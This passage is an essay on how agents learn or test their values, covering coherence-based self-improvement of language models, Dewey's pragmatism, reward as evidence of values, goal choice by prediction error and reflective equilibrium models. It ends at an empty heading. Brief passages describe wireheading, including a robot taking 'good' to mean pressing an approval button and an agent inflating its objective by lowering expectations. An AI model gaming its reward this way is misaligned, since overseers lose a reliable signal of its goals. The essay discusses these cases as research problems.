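Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, give a general account of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers by the probability the model gives to all of them together, and show that the most coherent set is also the one with the shortest description, as measured by the model. A set with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits to describe, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10, so the method favours the first.

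The model learned these probabilities earlier, when it was trained on an enormous amount of text. Qiu and colleagues therefore say that the supervision is already in the model. They prove that, among methods that prefer short descriptions, the one with the best accuracy guarantee uses the probabilities that most closely match the process producing the true answers. If a model had been trained only on astrologers' writing, the shortest description would probably be astrological, and making its answers more coherent would make them more consistently astrological.

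The third task comes closest to a question about values. But its test counted a response as better if most of four people preferred it, so the model was judged on how well it predicted people's preferences. Wen and colleagues also used the method to help train a version of the AI assistant Claude. That version did about as well overall as one trained with human labels when scored by another model that the company uses to rate responses. These results are impressive evidence that a model can recover human standards from what it has read, but they leave open whether those standards are right.

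The method failed when the model had no reason to expect the standard used to score it. Wen and colleagues imagined a reader who loves poems about the sun. They made pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, counted that one as better, and told the model only to judge which poem was better. Its labels were no more accurate than random guesses. It could have labelled the poems coherently by rhythm or imagery, but it would have needed some evidence from the reader to learn that she preferred poems about the sun.

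## Can experience test an agent's values?

The poem lover could have told the model what she liked. An agent that has to choose its own aims may have nobody to tell it, but it can try things and see how they turn out. The Emmy who reads every Saturday may expect not to enjoy climbing, but one morning on the cliffs could change her mind. The pragmatists, American philosophers who began writing in the 1870s, developed this idea into a theory in which a value is a hypothesis that acting a certain way will prove satisfactory, and we test it by acting on it.

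### Removing a doubt

The theory grew out of an account of belief. In *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), Charles Sanders Peirce described doubt as an uneasy state that we struggle to leave, and belief as a calm one that guides what we do. He called the struggle inquiry. A woman who walks home over the same bridge every day does not inquire whether the bridge is there. If a flood washes it away, her habit fails and she has to look for another route. Her inquiry ends when she has a belief she can act on.

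Peirce compared four ways of getting rid of a doubt. A person can cling to the belief she has and avoid anything that might disturb it. She can believe what an institution tells everyone to believe. She can believe whatever seems agreeable to reason, as Peirce thought many metaphysicians had done. Or she can use the method of science, which settles the question by something her thinking does not affect. With any of the first three, she is likely to meet people who used the same method and reached different beliefs, and then her doubt returns.

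An agent in a dark room has no doubts, and neither does one whose model and values are perfectly consistent. For Peirce, this lack of doubt would not make their beliefs secure. The woman's belief about the bridge is more secure because, if it were false, she would soon discover the error at the river.

Peirce was reluctant to apply this method to questions about how to live. In lectures in 1898, he recommended relying on instinct and sentiment for life's most important decisions. John Dewey, a younger pragmatist, did apply it to such questions, so he had to explain what could contradict a value.

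### Prizing and appraising

Dewey set out his answer in *Theory of Valuation* (1939). He distinguished prizing something, which means liking it or being drawn to it, from appraising it, which means asking whether to prize it. Elizabeth Anderson's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the difference with a woman who likes ice cream but cannot digest lactose. As long as she eats it without thinking, she only prizes it. She starts to appraise it when she notices that it gives her a stomach ache. She could give up ice cream, take pills with it or buy a lactose-free kind. She decides that the pills would be a nuisance and that the lactose-free kind tastes just as good, so she comes to want the lactose-free kind instead.

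Her judgement is a prediction that eating lactose-free ice cream will have certain consequences and that she will value them. Either part can be wrong. She may get a stomach ache anyway, or she may find after a week that she misses regular ice cream. Anderson sums up the form of such judgements as "try it, you'll like it". In this theory, the results of acting on a value, and our reactions to them, can contradict the value as the river contradicts a belief.

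Dewey called the aim that comes out of an appraisal an end-in-view. In an essay reprinted in 1964, he compared it to a man's idea of a house he is going to build. The idea is different from the finished house. The man uses it to direct his work, so he can judge it as he judges his tools, by how well it serves him. Dewey thought that people misuse the maxim "the end justifies the means" when they let their professed end excuse their means without looking at what those means actually bring about.

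### What an end costs

Dewey also thought that we can't know how much to want something until we know what it takes to get it. In another of Anderson's examples, a woman is walking to a lake when she comes to a deep ditch. The only log that will reach across is narrow at one end, and she has bad balance. A hungry-looking bear is also on the other side. She decides that getting to the lake is not so attractive after all.

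A decision theorist could describe this without supposing that her ends have changed. Suppose reaching the lake has a value of 10 to her, falling off the log has a value of −50, and her probability of falling is 0.3. Crossing then has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −8, so she stays. But she still values the lake at 10, and she would set off if someone removed the bear and built a bridge.

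Dewey's case is stronger when a person has no fixed weights. Anderson describes a man buying a suit, who usually cares more about price and durability than about style. He needs this suit for job interviews and may wear it only once, and if he gets the job, he may come to care more about style. He can't work out from his old priorities how much each quality should count now, so he has to decide in the shop. A utility function that covered every possible purchase would already contain the answer, but few people have preferences that complete. He could fill the gap in several ways and still have coherent preferences. Dewey's method gives him a further check, because he can wear the suit and find out whether he is glad he bought it.

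Dewey's best-known example comes from Charles Lamb's comic essay *Upon Roast Pig*. In the story, people ate their meat raw until a swineherd's son, Bo-bo, accidentally burned down the family's cottage with the pigs inside. He touched one of the pigs, burned his fingers, put them in his mouth and discovered roast pork. After that, people burned down a house whenever they wanted more. Dewey remarks that if an end had its value entirely apart from the means, this would not be ridiculous, since the people wanted roast pork and got it. It is ridiculous because they could have had the same pork by burning some firewood instead.

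Dewey also thought that the care a person takes over the means to an end is the best sign of what she values. In a passage from *Theory of Valuation* that the commentator McDonald quotes, Dewey says this care counts for more than how precious she says the end is.

The roast-pig story is a good argument against judging an end on its own. But burning down cottages to roast pigs is absurd only because the people also want somewhere to live. If they enjoyed rebuilding their cottages as much as they enjoyed pork, burning them down would be expensive but not absurd.

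### Satisfactory by what standard?

Science can tell people how to achieve their ends, but in *A Note on Science and Morality* (1956), the philosopher Gordon Clark asks how a study of means could tell anyone which ends to choose. His examples are people who ruin their health to make money, risk their lives to win a motor race, or give up comfort to become dictators.

Clark also questions Dewey's view that an enjoyment counts as a value only when it results from intelligent action. If Clark happens to arrive at a friend's house in time for roast turkey, Dewey's theory implies that eating it is a value for the friend's wife, who cooked it, but a mere enjoyment for Clark. Clark sees no reason for this restriction and finds it just as plausible that a pleasure is worth less the more trouble it takes to produce.

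The objection to Dewey has a more general form. To find an outcome satisfactory, a person must already have a standard. If she got that standard from an earlier test, she needed another standard for that test. Either the series of standards never ends, or it ends with something that she simply likes.

According to Anderson, Dewey accepts that deliberation always stops at some prizing that the person is not questioning at the time. The woman at the ditch does not ask whether she should mind being injured, but she could ask this later, perhaps because caution has made her life dull. A person can question any prizing at some point, but not all of them at once.

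This reply deals with the regress, since a test requires only a standard that isn't currently in question. It doesn't show that people who test their values will come to agree. Suppose Ada tries "cool" for a week and Ben tries "heat". Ada shivers and Ben sweats, so both go back to their old settings, more confident in them. The experiment was worth doing, because Ada might have found that she slept better in the cold. But she learned only about herself, which gives Ben no reason to change.

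Dewey wanted more agreement than this. In Anderson's account, he thought that we should revise our value judgements in light of their consequences for everyone, and that the good is what people with foresight and wide sympathies want. This would rule out Clark's dictator. But a dictator who enjoys power and feels little for other people may find his life entirely satisfactory. His subjects may eventually give him reasons to regret it, but they may not. Clark complains that Dewey calls such people dishonest or morally deficient when his theory ought to supply an argument that would persuade them.

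Eames, in *The Cognitive and the Noncognitive*, presents the problem as a dilemma. If every appraisal comes down to an immediate liking, Dewey's theory is a form of subjectivism. If every liking depends on inquiry, nothing exists but thought, and the theory is a form of idealism. On Anderson's reading, Dewey can avoid idealism because infants like and dislike things before they can think about them. He can soften the subjectivism because thinking about things changes what people like. This leaves him with a kind of subjectivism in which people can still make mistakes.

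### Learning new ends

In *Practical Induction* (1997), Elijah Millgram rejects Clark's assumption that experience teaches us only about means. He argues that an agent who could only work out how to get what she already wanted would do badly in unfamiliar circumstances, because she would have formed her desires in familiar ones. An agent also has to learn what matters, and Millgram thinks she does so by induction from experience, much as she learns that ice is slippery. Her feelings of pleasure and displeasure serve as observations.

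Suppose Emmy takes a job as a night porter because she wants peace and quiet. After a few weeks, she notices that the quiet hours drag and that she looks forward to guests who arrive late and want to talk. She concludes that she likes company at work and looks for a job in a café. She could not have reached this conclusion by calculating how to get what she wanted, since she wanted to be left alone.

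Clark could reply that Emmy must have wanted company all along. If she did, she was wrong about one of her own aims and found out through experience. So an agent with no external utility function can still be mistaken about what to aim at and discover the mistake.

Like any induction, hers can go wrong. A few weeks in one hotel are not much evidence about quiet jobs in general, and the nights may drag because she is short of sleep, so she has to decide what her feelings are evidence of.

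### Reward as evidence

Wentworth and Lorell (2024) offer a theory of this kind of learning in *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*. People often say that they thought they wanted something, then tried it and found it disappointing. They seem to have had a false belief about their own values, which they needed evidence to correct. Facts about the outside world do not seem to be evidence of what to want, as Ada and Ben found with their thermometers. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the evidence is reward, a signal in the brain that makes things feel good or bad.

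Their example is a man who eats escamoles for the first time. He enjoys the taste, so he comes to believe that escamoles are good. When somebody tells him that they are ant larvae, he feels disgusted and his opinion falls. Somebody else tells him that they are very healthy. He already believes that he values health, so his opinion rises again, without any new feeling. Finally, he reflects that he would feel disgust at any insect in his mouth, whatever his values were, so he gives the disgust less weight.

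We can check the last step with Bayes's rule. Suppose that after the first taste he gives a probability of 0.8 to escamoles being good by his own values. His values would produce disgust with probability 0.1 if they are good and 0.8 if they are not. If he knows of no other cause of disgust, feeling it lowers his probability to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.16), or about 0.33. Suppose instead he knows that insects disgust him nine times out of ten for reasons unconnected with his values. Disgust then has a probability of 0.91 if escamoles are good and 0.98 if they are not, so feeling it lowers his probability only to about 0.79. Lorell compares this to a wet pavement, which is weaker evidence of rain if the sprinklers are on.

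Everitt and Hutter's chess agent also treated rewards as evidence, but it used them to learn what its owner wanted, whereas the man eating escamoles is trying to learn what he wants himself.

### What reward is evidence of

In the wet pavement comparison, the rain exists whether or not the pavement is wet. It is less clear what a person's values are, apart from the feelings that are supposed to be evidence of them. If a good feeling were enough to make its object valuable, the man could never be wrong about escamoles while he was enjoying them.

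In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell answer this question with the analogy of a television that shows a strange object generated by a computer. The object does not exist anywhere, but a viewer can discover a scratch on it and correctly predict that the scratch will still be there later. The object counts as a thing because describing it is a compact way to describe all the pictures. Similarly, they say, a person has values to the extent that a compact description of what she values accounts for the rewards in her brain.

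On this view, a single reward can be misleading about a person's values, but all her rewards together determine those values. The man's disgust is misleading if it does not fit the pattern of his other rewards. His rewards could not all be misleading, because he has no values independent of them. A commenter on the essay mentions rats that dislike salt until their bodies run short of it. We could say that the rats' values change, or that they value a healthy salt balance throughout. Wentworth and Lorell prefer the second description if it explains the rats' reactions more compactly. They accept that a person's rewards might not form a pattern, in which case she would have no values in this sense.

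This is another kind of coherence, so a person's values would depend on whatever produced her rewards, just as a language model's most coherent labels depend on the text it learned from. One commenter imagines a child whose friends have a puritan work ethic, so that dutiful work comes to feel good to her. If her parents had encouraged her to solve puzzles, she might have got the same feeling from an insight. A compact description of her rewards would now include a love of duty, but she may later wonder whether she endorses it.

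Explaining feelings away raises a similar problem. One reader, discussing the claim that reward is our evidence about our values, describes a sadist who enjoys hurting people but does not want to, and so avoids it. He could dismiss his pleasure as a quirk of his brain, as the man dismissed his disgust. But another sadist could trust his pleasure and dismiss his qualms as a product of his upbringing. Every feeling, including those a person trusts, has some cause in his brain or past, so finding the cause of a feeling is not enough to show that it misleads him about his values.

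Wentworth and Lorell treat the rush from a drug as unreliable evidence, like a television picture that suddenly turns half blue. A commenter asks who decides that the rush is unreliable. Some drug users say that the drug is interfering with their brains, while others say that it is awesome and they want more. The commenter suggests that their answers differ because of how each user feels about being a person who takes the drug.

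Aronowitz's *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* (2024) argues that a person's values include more than the rewards or expected values her brain represents. For example, if an honest student never thinks of cheating, her honesty may lie in which options she considers rather than in any score she gives to cheating.

### Altering one's own reward

*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, an essay by the researcher Steven Byrnes, explains how reward could shape what an agent wants without being what it wants. He imagines an agent called DEDRA, who acts on her desires, and a demon that edits them. When DEDRA gets something, the demon compares how much she desired it with the reward it brought. If her desire was 10 and the reward was −5, the demon lowers her desire. The demon stands for a simple learning rule. Because the demon does not understand the world, it has to guess which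 of DEDRA's thoughts led to the error.

DEDRA can notice by herself that her value estimates disagree with her predictions of reward, and change one to match the other. But according to Byrnes, only the demon can systematically direct her desires towards particular things in the world. He calls this "normative grounding". The phrase may overstate what the demon does, because it would do the same for any reward signal, good or bad.

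DEDRA need not want the signal itself. She may learn as a child that sweets bring reward, and years later that certain brain signals accompany that reward. By then she already predicts the reward accurately, so the demon has no error to correct and gives her no desire for the signals. Byrnes therefore thinks that an agent like her might or might not wirehead.

Suppose DEDRA could take a pill that made filing tax returns feel wonderful. If reward is evidence of her values, the pill would give her false evidence that she valued filing tax returns, which she could ignore because she knew about the pill. If reward instead constitutes her values, the pill would make her value filing tax returns. She could then give herself any values she liked, including some that she could satisfy by doing almost nothing.

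Wentworth and Lorell's view falls between these. They count a drug rush as interference, but they say lasting changes to the body, such as ageing or pregnancy, can change what a person values. If DEDRA took the pill every day for the rest of her life, a compact description of her rewards would have to include it, so taking it would presumably count as a change of values too.

That would tell her what her values would be after taking the pill, but she has to decide beforehand. Byrnes writes that he would not mind coming to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but would mind very much if his brain gradually made him stop loving his children. He judges both changes by his present values, as the realistic chess agent did. He could not improve on this judgement by trying the second change to see whether he liked it, because a trial is evidence only if it could go badly, and a father who no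 longer loved his children might be content.

### Choosing goals by pleasant surprise

The pragmatists explain how to test a goal once someone has thought of it. In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) proposes a rule an agent could use to choose its goals. The rule is an endogenous objective because it depends on the agent's own estimates. The agent picks a state of the world as its goal and gives itself a reward of 1 for each step it spends in that state and 0 for every other step.

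An ordinary learning agent would then maximise its expected discounted reward. Gershman's agent maximises its expected prediction errors instead. The error at one step is

δ = *r* + γ*V̂*′ − *V̂*

This is the right side of the Bellman equation minus the left, with *V̂* and *V̂*′ as the agent's value estimates for its present and next states. It is positive when things go better than the agent expected. If we add up the errors over time, discounting the later ones, every estimate except the first appears twice with opposite signs and cancels out. That leaves

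*U* = *V* − *V̂*

where *V* is the value the agent can actually attain from its starting state and *V̂* is its estimate for that state.

Suppose the agent is at its goal, a hilltop, and can stay there forever. If γ is 0.9, *V* is 10. If the agent's estimate is only 6, and it holds that estimate fixed while it adds up the errors, the error at each step is 1 + 0.9 × 6 − 6 = 0.4 and the discounted errors add up to 4, which is 10 − 6. Once the agent learns that the hilltop is worth 10, the error at each step is 1 + 9 − 10 = 0. *U* is then 0 and the agent loses interest in the hilltop, whereas an agent that minimised surprise would have every reason to stay.

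Gershman's agent uses the same formula to choose between goals. The table shows how the formula would apply to a pianist deciding what to practise.

| Piece | Attainable value *V* | Her estimate *V̂* | *U* |
|---|---|---|---|
| One she has mastered | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| A new sonata within her reach | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| A concerto far beyond her | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A showpiece she overrates | 5 | 9 | −4 |

She chooses the sonata, although the piece she has mastered is worth more. Gershman also considers a mixture of value and surprise, *V* − (1 − α)*V̂*, where α is the weight on value. If α is 0.5, the mastered piece scores 5 and the sonata 5.5, so she still practises the sonata. Once she has learned the sonata and raised her estimate of its value to 8, it scores 4, and she goes back to the mastered piece.

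The last row of the table is also relevant to a mistake in the paper, which states that expected prediction error is positive when estimates are too optimistic. By the paper's own equation, it is negative. The equation fits the rest of Gershman's account, in which people put off bad surprises and hurry towards good ones. He cites research showing that people at risk of Huntington's disease tend to underestimate their risk and avoid genetic tests. With a discount factor of 0.9, postponing a disappointment of 4 by ten steps reduces its present weight to about 1.4.

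The theory fits some facts about how people choose goals. In one experiment that Gershman describes, experimenters asked children to fetch a pencil from a room where pencils were attached to the wall. Most took one within easy reach, but when the experimenters suggested making a game of it, the children preferred pencils that they had to jump for. Adults do similar things, such as visiting 46,495 pubs to set a record. Gershman calls record breakers' goals essentially arbitrary, but notes how efficiently people pursue such goals once they choose them.

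The pianist needs to know *V* to calculate *U*, but if she knew that the sonata was worth 8, she would raise her estimate to 8, and *U* would be 0. An agent whose estimates are as good as its evidence allows cannot expect them to be too low. She would instead need an indirect sign that she was underrating a piece, such as how much a few days of practice had improved her playing. Gershman discusses learning systems that use their own progress in this way, and acknowledges that his proposal is not yet a practical algorithm.

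Still, the rule favours one goal over others that are equally coherent, which consistency could not do. It favours a goal that the agent has underrated and can reach. A forger whose work keeps turning out better than he expected would score as well as a surgeon improving at the same rate. The agent could also raise *U* by lowering its expectations. If the pianist persuaded herself that the sonata was worth nothing, *U* would rise from 3 to 8. Gershman's formula rules this out only by holding the estimate fixed.

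### Contentment under bad conditions

If Gershman is right about people, their feelings are a doubtful test of their values. He cites a gambling experiment in which people's happiness from moment to moment depended strongly on whether recent results had been better or worse than they expected. Someone who expects 9 and gets 8 may feel worse than someone who expects 1 and gets 3. We could correct for this by adding the expectations back if we knew what they were, but people who expect little may also come to want little.

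Jon Elster studied such changes in *Sour Grapes* (1983). The title refers to the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called preferences adaptive when they adjust, without the person intending it, to what is possible. He distinguished this from a deliberate effort to want only what one can have, which the Stoics recommended.

Suppose a girl lives in a village where only boys go to school. She comes to feel that school is not for people like her, and at fifteen she truthfully says that she is content. Her beliefs about the village are accurate, her preferences contain no cycles, and her life is as satisfactory as she predicted. If a value is a hypothesis about what will prove satisfactory, she seems to have confirmed hers.

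Dewey could reply that the girl has tested only half of the hypothesis. In Anderson's account, we must also ask whether living by different values would give more satisfactory results, and we do not know the consequences of trials that nobody has made. She is like the robot that never visited the second room. Dewey was also aware of how her preferences could have arisen. He thought that children start with impulses that could lead to many different desires, and that other people shape those desires by what they permit.

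Elster suggested a way to tell adaptation from learning. An adaptive preference tends to reverse when the options change, whereas one that comes from experience tends to last. Suppose a girl has no interest in going to a school that excludes girls. If the school starts admitting girls and she soon wants to go, her earlier lack of interest was probably an adaptation to being excluded. If she attends for two years, loses her place and still wants to go back, she has probably learned something about school.

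This test is useful, but she can't take it until somebody opens the school, and because she is content, she has little reason to ask for one. Taking the test may also change the person who judges the result. For example, people who have tried heroin often still want it long after they have lost their supply, but few of us would conclude that they have learned how good it is.

Dewey would look at the wider consequences. School gives the girl more things to try and makes her better at judging them, while heroin does the opposite. Most people would find this a good reason to trust her preference for school and distrust the addict's for heroin. But this reasoning assumes that wider choices and better judgement make a life better, and someone who cared more about peace of mind could compare the girl's life with and without school and prefer the one without.

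## Can reflective equilibrium settle what an agent should aim at?

People may disagree about whether school was good for the village girl because some care more about wide choices and others about peace of mind. They could then examine these standards. Philosophers usually do this by reflective equilibrium, a method in which a person adjusts her principles and her judgements about particular cases until they support one another. Dewey wanted people to revise their ends by acting on them, whereas this method relies mostly on thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

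### From inference to ethics

*Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (Beisbart and Brun, 2024) traces the method to Nelson Goodman, who wanted to know what justifies rules of inference. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), he answered that we change a rule if it leads to an inference we refuse to accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule we refuse to change. For example, Emmy might reason by the rule that whatever has always been true of her will always be true of her. She has been alive every day so far, but she refuses to infer that she will live forever, so she restricts the rule.

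John Rawls named reflective equilibrium and used it to defend his theory of justice in 1971. He started from "considered judgements", which a person makes when she knows the relevant facts, is not upset or frightened, and does not stand to gain from the answer. He also excluded judgements in which she has little confidence. Joseph Raz objected that low confidence is no reason to exclude a judgement before reflection begins. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a person with far-right views who feels a faint sympathy for equality. If he must exclude that sympathy at the start, he may never discover principles that would support it.

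If a person only looks for principles that match her initial judgements, with minor corrections, she reaches a narrow equilibrium. Rawls preferred a wide equilibrium, in which she also considers rival principles and the arguments for and against them. Norman Daniels developed this idea by adding background theories, such as theories of what a person is, how societies work and what morality is for.

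Daniels required background theories to have some support independent of the judgements they are used to defend. Suppose someone judges that nobody should be very badly off, and defends this by claiming that people are not responsible for their choices. The claim gives her judgement some new support if she came to believe it by studying how brains work, but not if she believes it only because she can't bear to see anyone badly off.

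### Two suits and two children

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses a familiar set of three claims that are plausible separately but inconsistent together:

- It is wrong to let a nearby child drown in order to save an expensive suit.
- You may spend money on such a suit even if a donation of the same size would save a child far away.
- The two situations do not differ in any way that matters morally.

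Suppose Emmy accepts all three. She looks for a principle and tries "save a life whenever it costs you only money". It fits the first and third claims, so she considers giving up the second. But the principle also applies to her next purchase, and the one after that, until she has nothing left to spare. She is confident that morality does not require this, so she changes the principle to "spend a tenth of your income on saving lives".

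But the new principle would allow her to walk past the drowning child if she had already given her tenth this year. She is more confident that this is wrong than she is of any principle, so she adds a duty to rescue anyone whom only she can save. She now rejects the third claim, because she is the only person at the pond, while many people could help the distant child. She has also changed the second claim, since she may buy the suit only if she has given her tenth.

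Her principles and judgements now agree, and she has acquired a new aim, to give away a tenth of her income. But someone else could have started with the same three claims, kept the first principle, and concluded that morality is far more demanding than they had thought.

Emmy might also learn something that makes her distrust a judgement. Peter Singer argues that our strong reactions to killing someone at close range are emotional responses that evolved before people could kill from a distance, and that the distance between killer and victim has no moral importance. He objects to reflective equilibrium because it relies on such reactions. Its defenders reply that his argument is a background theory like any other, so a person who finds it convincing can revise her judgements accordingly.

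Singer complains that a method that can absorb every objection is "close to vacuous". T. M. Scanlon, who defends reflective equilibrium, admits that this is largely correct, but replies that the method still excludes some views, since nobody may declare one class of judgements justified in advance or leave another class out. This does restrict how people argue, but it does not settle which of her three claims Emmy should give up.

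### Evidence of value or its source

Philosophers disagree about what Emmy has achieved by reaching equilibrium. Some moral realists, such as David Brink, think it can give her evidence of a moral truth that does not depend on her. Other philosophers think that something is valuable for her because she would accept it in equilibrium, so there is no further truth for her to discover.

If equilibrium is only evidence, Emmy can reach it and still be mistaken, like the castaway whose calendar and diary agreed on the wrong date. She also needs a reason to trust the judgements she started with. Richard Brandt objected that being confident of a moral judgement does not make it credible, so the equilibrium she reaches may be a coherent fiction. A realist can reply that Emmy has beliefs about when she judges well, such as that she is unfair when tired. But she probably learned this by noticing that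 her tired judgements disagreed with her other moral judgements, so she already trusted the others.

If reflective equilibrium is the source of value, an agent doesn't have to show that her judgements track anything. She can still make mistakes, for instance by wanting a suit that she would decide against after thinking longer. But Carlsmith finds this kind of inquiry suspiciously unconstrained. If the truth is whatever she would believe at the end of her reflection, she could conclude that she should maximise the number of bricks, and this would be right for her.

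The two views also treat disagreement differently. Suppose Emmy's equilibrium requires her to give a tenth of her income and Ann's requires her to give almost everything. If both equilibria are evidence of one truth about what everybody owes, at least one of them is misleading. If each equilibrium is the source of its owner's values, Emmy and Ann have different aims and neither is mistaken. Rawls avoided the question by describing the search for equilibrium as "a kind of psychology" that does not presuppose objective moral truths.

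Carlsmith also asks why anyone who doesn't believe in such truths should adjust her judgements. Emmy could save the nearby child, buy the suit, and stop thinking about it. One answer is that a slaveholder who followed his intuitions in every case would never have noticed that slavery was wrong. Carlsmith points out that this assumes an account of what made the slaveholder wrong. Another is that some people just like consistency. But then consistency would be a preference to be traded against others, whereas ethicists treat it as a requirement.

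### A formal model

Descriptions of reflective equilibrium are usually too vague to show where the method leads. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) therefore built a model that a computer can run, which they present in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*. The model contains a fixed set of sentences and the logical relations between them. An agent's commitments are the sentences she accepts, and her theory is a consistent set of principles chosen from the same sentences.

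Three scores, each at most 1, measure how good her position is:

- Account measures how closely the theory's implications match her commitments.
- Systematicity is higher when a theory has few principles and many implications.
- Faithfulness measures how many of her initial commitments she has kept.

Beisbart and colleagues weight and add these scores. In their main examples, the total is

*Z* = 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness

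The agent first keeps her commitments fixed and adopts the theory that gives the highest total. Then she keeps the theory fixed and adopts the commitments that give the highest total. She repeats these two steps until neither changes anything.

The examples use seven abstract sentences, two of which work well as principles. We can give them the following content. Each column shows what Emmy would accept if she adopted that principle and everything it implies.

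| Emmy should ... | Principle of honesty | Principle of pleasing people |
|---|---|---|
| answer every question truthfully | Accept | Reject |
| say whatever will please people most | Reject | Accept |
| tell a clerk who asks, and doesn't care, her real age | Accept | No view |
| tell Ann, who asks, that her novel is dull | Accept | Reject |
| tell Ann, who asks, that she has won a prize | Accept | Accept |
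| tell Bob, who asks, that his terrible singing is good | Reject | Accept |
| compliment a stranger on his hat | No view | Accept |

Suppose Emmy starts by accepting the principle of pleasing people, but also thinks she should tell the clerk her age, tell Ann about the prize, and tell Ann that her novel is dull. These commitments are inconsistent, because telling Ann that her novel is dull will not please her.

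To calculate account, we add 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each implication on which she has no commitment. We divide the sum by 7, square the result and subtract that from 1. Honesty contradicts one of her commitments and has two implications she has not considered, so the sum is 1.6 and account is 0.948. A theory with one principle has a systematicity of 1, and she has not yet dropped any commitments, so faithfulness is also 1. The total is 0.982. The theory that she should please people would score 0.940, so she adopts honesty.

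Next she revises her commitments. If she accepts everything that honesty implies, account rises to 1. Rejecting one of her four initial commitments lowers faithfulness to 1 − (1/7)<sup>2</sup>, or 0.980, and the total is 0.998. If she accepted everything else but still thought she should please people, the total would be 0.993. She therefore gives up pleasing people, and no further change improves her score. In this model, she removes a contradiction by giving up a principle she held at the start, because her judgements about cases fitted a different principle better.

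This result depends on the weights. If we swap the weights for account and faithfulness, she still adopts honesty as her theory but keeps her commitment to pleasing people, because the model now penalizes dropping it more than it penalizes the contradiction. Beisbart and colleagues would not call this an equilibrium, since they require the theory and commitments to be consistent with each other. They leave open whether the weights should be fixed by the method, vary with the topic, or be chosen by each agent. If each agent chooses, she would need some view of how much consistency matters before she could use the model to work out what matters.

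### Do different people end up in the same place?

Beisbart and colleagues prove that the agent's total score never falls and that the process always ends, though not always with the same result. Suppose Emmy starts with no principles and accepts the last five sentences in the table. She would tell Ann the truth about her novel and lie to Bob about his singing. Her judgements are consistent, but no single principle implies all of them.

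Emmy now has two best positions, one for each principle, and both score 0.992. At the first step, two theories are tied and the computer chooses between them at random. In the run that Beisbart and colleagues describe in detail, the choice leads to the position in which she tries to please everybody, but the other choice could have led to the position in which she is honest. If she had started with the judgement that she should not lie to Bob, the tie would have disappeared, and honesty would have been her only best position.

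Human reflection may involve something like this random choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a study in which the order and wording of moral problems affected professional philosophers' answers, even when they had thought about the problems before. Emmy might become honest because she happened to think about Ann's novel before she thought about Bob's singing.

Beisbart and colleagues also ran the model from 500 random starting points. In 95% of the runs, the agent reached the highest score possible from her starting point. In three-quarters of these, she ended up accepting exactly what her theory implied. These figures show that the process works well for each agent, but not that different agents will agree. Each best position is reachable from some starting point. For example, if Emmy starts out accepting everything in the last column, she stays there.

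Later simulations with the same model compared pairs of agents who started with different commitments. Even when each agent could reach just one equilibrium, the two reached the same one only about a quarter of the time. Reflection usually brought their positions a little closer together.

In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a different model, in which agents think about one case at a time. When an agent's intuition about a case conflicts with her principle, she can ignore the intuition, put the case aside, change the principle, or become more tolerant of cases that don't quite fit it. Two agents can therefore start with the same principle and intuitions, respond differently to one difficult case, and end up with different principles.

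In these simulations, agents who reflected alone tended to diverge. They diverged less when they shared intuitions, starting principles and ways of handling conflicts, but they did not always converge. Baumgaertner and Lassiter conclude that when real communities agree, it is probably because their members influence one another. Such agreement would be weak evidence of moral truth if people had mostly copied each other, but stronger evidence if they had exchanged arguments that each could check.

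Scanlon suggests that people who reach different equilibria should retrace their steps to find where they diverged and whether one of them made a worse decision there. If Emmy learns that a random choice made her a flatterer, she has a good reason to reconsider. But she and an honest friend might find no step that either regrets. Scanlon thinks we can then judge the two positions equally justified, and that this judgement can be objective. This answers the objection that the method makes justification relative to each person, but Emmy still has to decide what to tell Bob.

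### Learning when nothing is certain

In the formal model, an agent can revise any commitment, but the weights and the two steps stay fixed. Abram Demski wants to make these revisable too. His *Learning Normativity* (2020) is a research agenda for machines that learn "normativity", his term for correct behaviour, the sort of thing people express with the word "should".

His main example is language. Children learn correct grammar from adults who make mistakes, so they cannot simply copy what they hear. No known set of rules defines correct grammar exactly, and people's opinions about it can be wrong too. Yet children learn to speak well and can later improve on the rules their teachers gave them.

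Demski develops the agenda in *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*. Designers usually train a system with a loss function, which penalises its outputs for being wrong. If the function is slightly wrong, a system that optimises it hard can do serious damage. The system could learn the right function from people, but the designers would then need a perfect rule for learning from people, which they also lack. Demski therefore wants the system to treat feedback as fallible at every level, including feedback about how to interpret feedback.

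Suppose Emmy's household robot moves her lamp and thinks there is a 0.5 probability that this was a mistake. She shouts "Bad!", but the robot believes that her judgments are no better than chance when she is angry, so its probability stays at 0.5. The next day she tells it that she is right 80% of the time when she is angry. If the robot believes her, its probability that moving the lamp was a mistake rises to 0.8, although she has said nothing more about the lamp. If she later admits that 80% was too high, the robot will have to revise its probability again.

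Emmy could also criticise how the robot thinks. It might predict her approval most accurately by assuming that "good" means whatever makes her press a button marked "good". That assumption leads to wireheading, so she would want the robot to avoid thinking this way even before it had done any harm. Demski calls this process-level feedback. Because nobody can comment on every thought, the robot would have to generalise from a few examples and apply what it learned at one level to the others.

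Demski wants the robot's hypotheses to judge one another and themselves. A supervisor that judged the rest of the robot's thinking would be a simpler design, but it could also be wrong, and so could a second supervisor that checked the first. In a discussion of the essay, Demski admits that nobody knows quite how his proposal would work. How much the robot trusts a hypothesis could depend on how much it already trusts it, and one observation could indirectly change its trust in many hypotheses, in ways that seem to violate Bayes's rule.

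This is close to reflective equilibrium, since every part can be revised in light of the others, except that the robot also keeps receiving feedback from people. They are fallible, but they can correct it when its thinking has become consistent and wrong. Much still depends on how the robot interprets its first lessons. If it began by assuming that everything Emmy says is a joke, it would take her objection to this assumption as another joke.

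### Idealised values

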